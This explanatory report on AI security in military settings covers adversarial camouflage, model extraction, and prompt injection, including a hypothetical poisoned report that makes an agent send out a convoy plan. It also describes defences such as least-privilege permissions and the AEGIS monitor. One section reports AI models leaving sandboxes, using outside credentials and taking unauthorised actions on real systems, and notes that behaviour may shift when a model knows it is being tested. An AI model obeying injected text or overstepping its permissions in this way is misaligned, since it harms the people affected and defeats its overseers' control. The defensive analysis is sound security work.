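A vision model recognises objects by patterns it learned in training, which aren't always the ones a person would use. Paint or stickers on an object can therefore change how the model labels it, even when a person still recognises it. In 2018 a team led by Kevin Eykholt put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier labelled it as a different sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames.

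Finished products can be harder to fool than a classifier on its own. In 2025 a team from the University of California, Irvine, reported testing published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall they were much less successful than in earlier studies. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. Stickers that hide a stop sign must then work throughout the car's approach, whereas a fake sign may need to be detected only briefly.

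The same probably applies to a drone that marks a target after recognising it in a single frame. Suppose camouflage hides a missile launcher in 95 per cent of frames and the drone films it for two seconds, or 60 frames. If the frames were independent, the launcher would stay hidden in all 60 only about 5 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the launcher's real chance of staying hidden is higher. Requiring ten matching frames in a row before the drone marks a target would make decoys less effective but camouflage more effective. A thermal camera helps against both, since paint that hides a launcher from an ordinary camera does not hide a hot engine.

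### Copying a model through its answers

Someone with permission to query a model can save its answers and train another model to imitate them. In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the exact last layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface, for less than $20 in fees. That layer was only part of each model, but OpenAI changed its interface in response.

Imitating a large model's general behaviour takes far more questions. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy user might have in a few weeks. A limit on each account would hardly have slowed the companies, so a defender also has to look for groups of accounts sending similar questions.

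An enemy would struggle to open thousands of accounts on a classified network to query a model. The detector on a captured drone is easier to query because the captor needs no account. At 30 frames a second, it would label about 2.6 million images a day, unless the hardware limits how often it can run without fresh authorisation.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and that material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the Washington think tank FDD wrote to advise the US government, cites a British cyber agency's conclusion that this may make the problem impossible to eliminate.

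The benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026) measures how often such attacks succeed. It tested agents built on various models on 40 tasks, with and without hidden instructions in the material the agents used. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded in 19.6 per cent of runs according to an AI judge, or 15.4 per cent according to fixed tests. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. According to the AI judge, 26.3 per cent of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 8.4 per cent on the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

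An attacker can also try more than once. If each of ten poisoned documents had an independent 19.6 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one would work 89 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that resists one document is likely to resist similar ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection test in the document, but was more likely to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

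Armed forces are unusually exposed to hostile inputs because intelligence work involves reading what the enemy writes. A company can tell its agents to ignore email from strangers, but an agent that sorts intercepted messages or captured hard drives has to read material from untrusted sources. The enemy can hide instructions in its own files and wait for someone to collect them.

### A poisoned repair report

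In a hypothetical example, a logistics officer asks an AI agent to summarise 40 repair reports on a brigade's trucks and email the summary to the contractor who services the trucks. An enemy has broken into the contractor's computers and altered one report, adding an instruction, invisible on the page, to attach next week's convoy plan to the email. The agent follows the instruction and requests the plan using the officer's account.

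| What could be checked | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the officer log in properly? | Yes, with her card and PIN |
| Is the agent's certificate genuine? | Yes |
| Is the machine running approved software? | Yes, according to its attestation |
| Are the model's weights unaltered? | Yes, the hash matches |
| May this officer read the convoy plan? | Yes, she helped to write it |
| Does a summary of repair reports require the convoy plan? | No, but no rule covers this |

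An identity-based policy covers only the first five questions, so the gateway releases the plan. In the earlier targeting example, the stolen dashboard account could not read the model's weights because no rule allowed it. Here a rule allows the request because the agent has inherited all of the officer's permissions. The email also goes to an approved address over an approved connection.

FDD calls most failures of this kind "authority failures", meaning the agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do.

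### Limiting what an agent may do

The first remedy is to give each agent its own identity instead of letting it use the officer's. The log then shows whether the agent or the officer opened a file, and the policy can give the agent fewer rights than the officer. FDD warns that actions become difficult to attribute when agents start other agents. Each new agent therefore needs its own identity, tied to the person who gave the original task.

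Narrow permissions would stop the theft of the convoy plan. The rule could be:

*agent's rights = officer's rights ∩ files the task needs*

The symbol ∩ means that a file must be in both groups. If the officer may open 5,000 files and the task needs 40, a hijacked agent can reach only those 40. The permission could also expire after ten minutes, so an attacker can't use it later. FDD wants federal purchasing rules to require "least agency", a principle from the software security group OWASP that gives an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires.

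The list of permitted files must be ready before the agent reads any reports, or text hidden in them could influence what goes on the list. The list is easy to write for a summary of 40 named reports, but much harder if the officer asks why the trucks keep breaking down, because nobody knows in advance which files will contain the answer.

For such open-ended tasks, the gateway can check each action in light of earlier ones. For instance, it could let an agent open the convoy plan but then block that agent from sending anything outside the network. This would protect the plan but also stop some legitimate emails.

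Another remedy is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Software can mark the reports as data, and developers can train a model to ignore commands in the marked text, but the model may still make mistakes. A stricter design uses two models. One plans the work from the officer's request and never reads the reports. The other reads the reports but can't open files or send email, so the hidden line could spoil the summary but couldn't make that model open or send the convoy plan. The drawback is that the first model can't revise its plan in response to anything in the reports.

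Finally, a person can confirm actions before they happen. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to check, an officer spends about 33 minutes a day approving them. If one action in 10,000 is hostile, she will see one about every 50 days, and by then she may be approving everything out of habit. It makes more sense to ask her only about serious steps, such as sending data off the network or passing on a target. The screen should show the actual recipient and attachments, since a hijacked agent could write a misleading description of them.

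None of these measures would catch an attack that needs no extra access. If the hidden line made the agent list 12 broken trucks as ready, the agent would open only permitted files and send only a permitted email. The officer would notice the error only by comparing the summary with the reports.

### A monitor for agents on supercomputers

In November 2026 researchers at Texas Tech University and Nvidia described a way to enforce such limits while an agent works. Scientific supercomputers have the same problem as the logistics officer, because an agent inherits its user's access to every project. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose a system called AEGIS that checks an agent's behaviour:

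1. Before a job starts, its owner or a program writes a profile of the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
2. A sensor in each machine's operating system records which files the agent opens, where it connects and which programs it starts.
3. Every second, the sensor sends a signed record to a central verifier.
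4. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for one agent writing a file that another agent soon reads, which may mean they are passing stolen data.
5. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, pauses it, or ends it and cancels its credentials.

The team tested four attacks on one 256-core machine: poisoned data files, a temporary folder shared by several users, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS caught each attack in all three trials, typically half a second after it began. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had leaked. That is very little of a scientific dataset, but 519 bytes could hold 16 encryption keys or a list of target coordinates.

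AEGIS caught the attack in all 12 trials, but this is limited evidence. The trials repeated only four attacks, and a system that missed one attack in five would still catch all 12 about 7 per cent of the time. AEGIS also raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but a system that wrongly flagged one action in 100, far too many for a busy network, would do the same about two times in three.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the quality of the profile. In simulated tests, a profile that restricted only file locations caught none of the four attacks. AEGIS also detects violations after they start instead of preventing them, and it relies on a sound operating system and control plane. An intruder with the access that hackers reportedly gained at Cloud One might be able to switch AEGIS off.

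On a supercomputer, the main worry is that an agent will leak data through its encrypted connection to an outside company's language model. A military version could close that route by running the model on the classified network. A thief would then need another way to get data out, such as an email to an ally or a file sent through a cross-domain solution. Existing classification labels could supply part of each profile.

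Writing the rest of the profile would be harder, because an intelligence analyst's questions change with the news, while scientists submit planned jobs to a scheduler. Pausing an agent that tracks incoming missiles could also lead to deaths, whereas pausing a scientific job wastes some computing time. A unit without a link to headquarters would need its own verifier.

### Agents that exceed their permissions without an attacker

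An agent can break its limits without any hidden instructions, because doing so helps it finish its task. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5.

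This is a large improvement, but the newer model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in a separate set of Anthropic's tests, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

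Models have also acted without authorisation on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the real internet. Armed forces run frequent exercises, so the same kind of mistake could connect a military agent to a live network when its instructions describe a simulated one.

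In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explains that its operational security failed and that the models showed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Such behaviour seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in under 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. If GenAI.mil's half a million regular users each received 20 outputs a day from agents, a rate of 0.01 per cent would still mean 1,000 such events a day.

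The limits that contain a hijacked agent also work here. They must be enforced outside the model, since an instruction to stay within bounds is only more text for the model to interpret. Administrators should also remove spare passwords and keys from any machine an agent can use.

### Letting AI agents run the gateway

Some researchers want AI agents to make access decisions. This would appeal to an armed force whose rules may depend on a tired young service member in the field. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, argue that fixed rules cover only situations people anticipated, while a language model can interpret a new situation, explain its decision and follow a changed policy as soon as someone updates the text.

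In their design, one AI agent coordinates eight specialists. Three of them, which check identity, certificates and threats, can each refuse a request outright. If none refuses, others rate matters such as the device's condition and the requester's role. The coordinator then calculates a weighted average, where *s* is each specialist's trust score and *c* is its confidence:

*T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … )*

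It allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.70 for a less sensitive zone or 0.85 for a classified one.

The team built a simulated battlefield network for a coalition of two nations and their partners and tried 160 invented requests, half of which the system should have refused. They compared the agents with a simple program that used fixed rules to apply the same policies.

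| | AI agents | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Forbidden requests allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 5 | 0 |
| Time per decision | 46 to 134 seconds | Under 1 millisecond |

The published counts add up to 78 forbidden and 82 legitimate requests instead of 80 of each, but this hardly affects the comparison. The agents ran without a GPU, so better hardware should make them faster. The test was also easy for the fixed rules, because the invented requests contained only the kinds of problem the rules covered. The researchers' best argument is that AI can handle situations no rule anticipates, but they did not test this with their 160 requests.

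The averaging can also approve an action that the requester's role forbids. In one of the paper's examples, four specialists gave full trust scores, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. If the last one, which checks whether the role allows the action, had instead given a score of 0 with the same confidence, *T* would have been 2.35/3.30, or 0.71. That fails in the classified zone but passes in the less sensitive one.

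The main objection is that AI agents give attackers another target. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model that reads request details and policy documents might follow instructions hidden in either. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection. They argue that a compromised specialist could block access but not grant it by itself. But all the specialists use the same model, so an attack that works on one might work on the rest. The coordinator can also issue access tokens, so an attacker who hijacked it could open any resource.

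It would be safer to grant access by fixed rules and let AI agents only refuse or question requests that the rules allow. A hijacked agent could then lock people out but not let an intruder in. Frequent wrongful refusals would still be a nuisance. At the error rate in this test, an analyst who made 50 legitimate requests a day would have about three refused.
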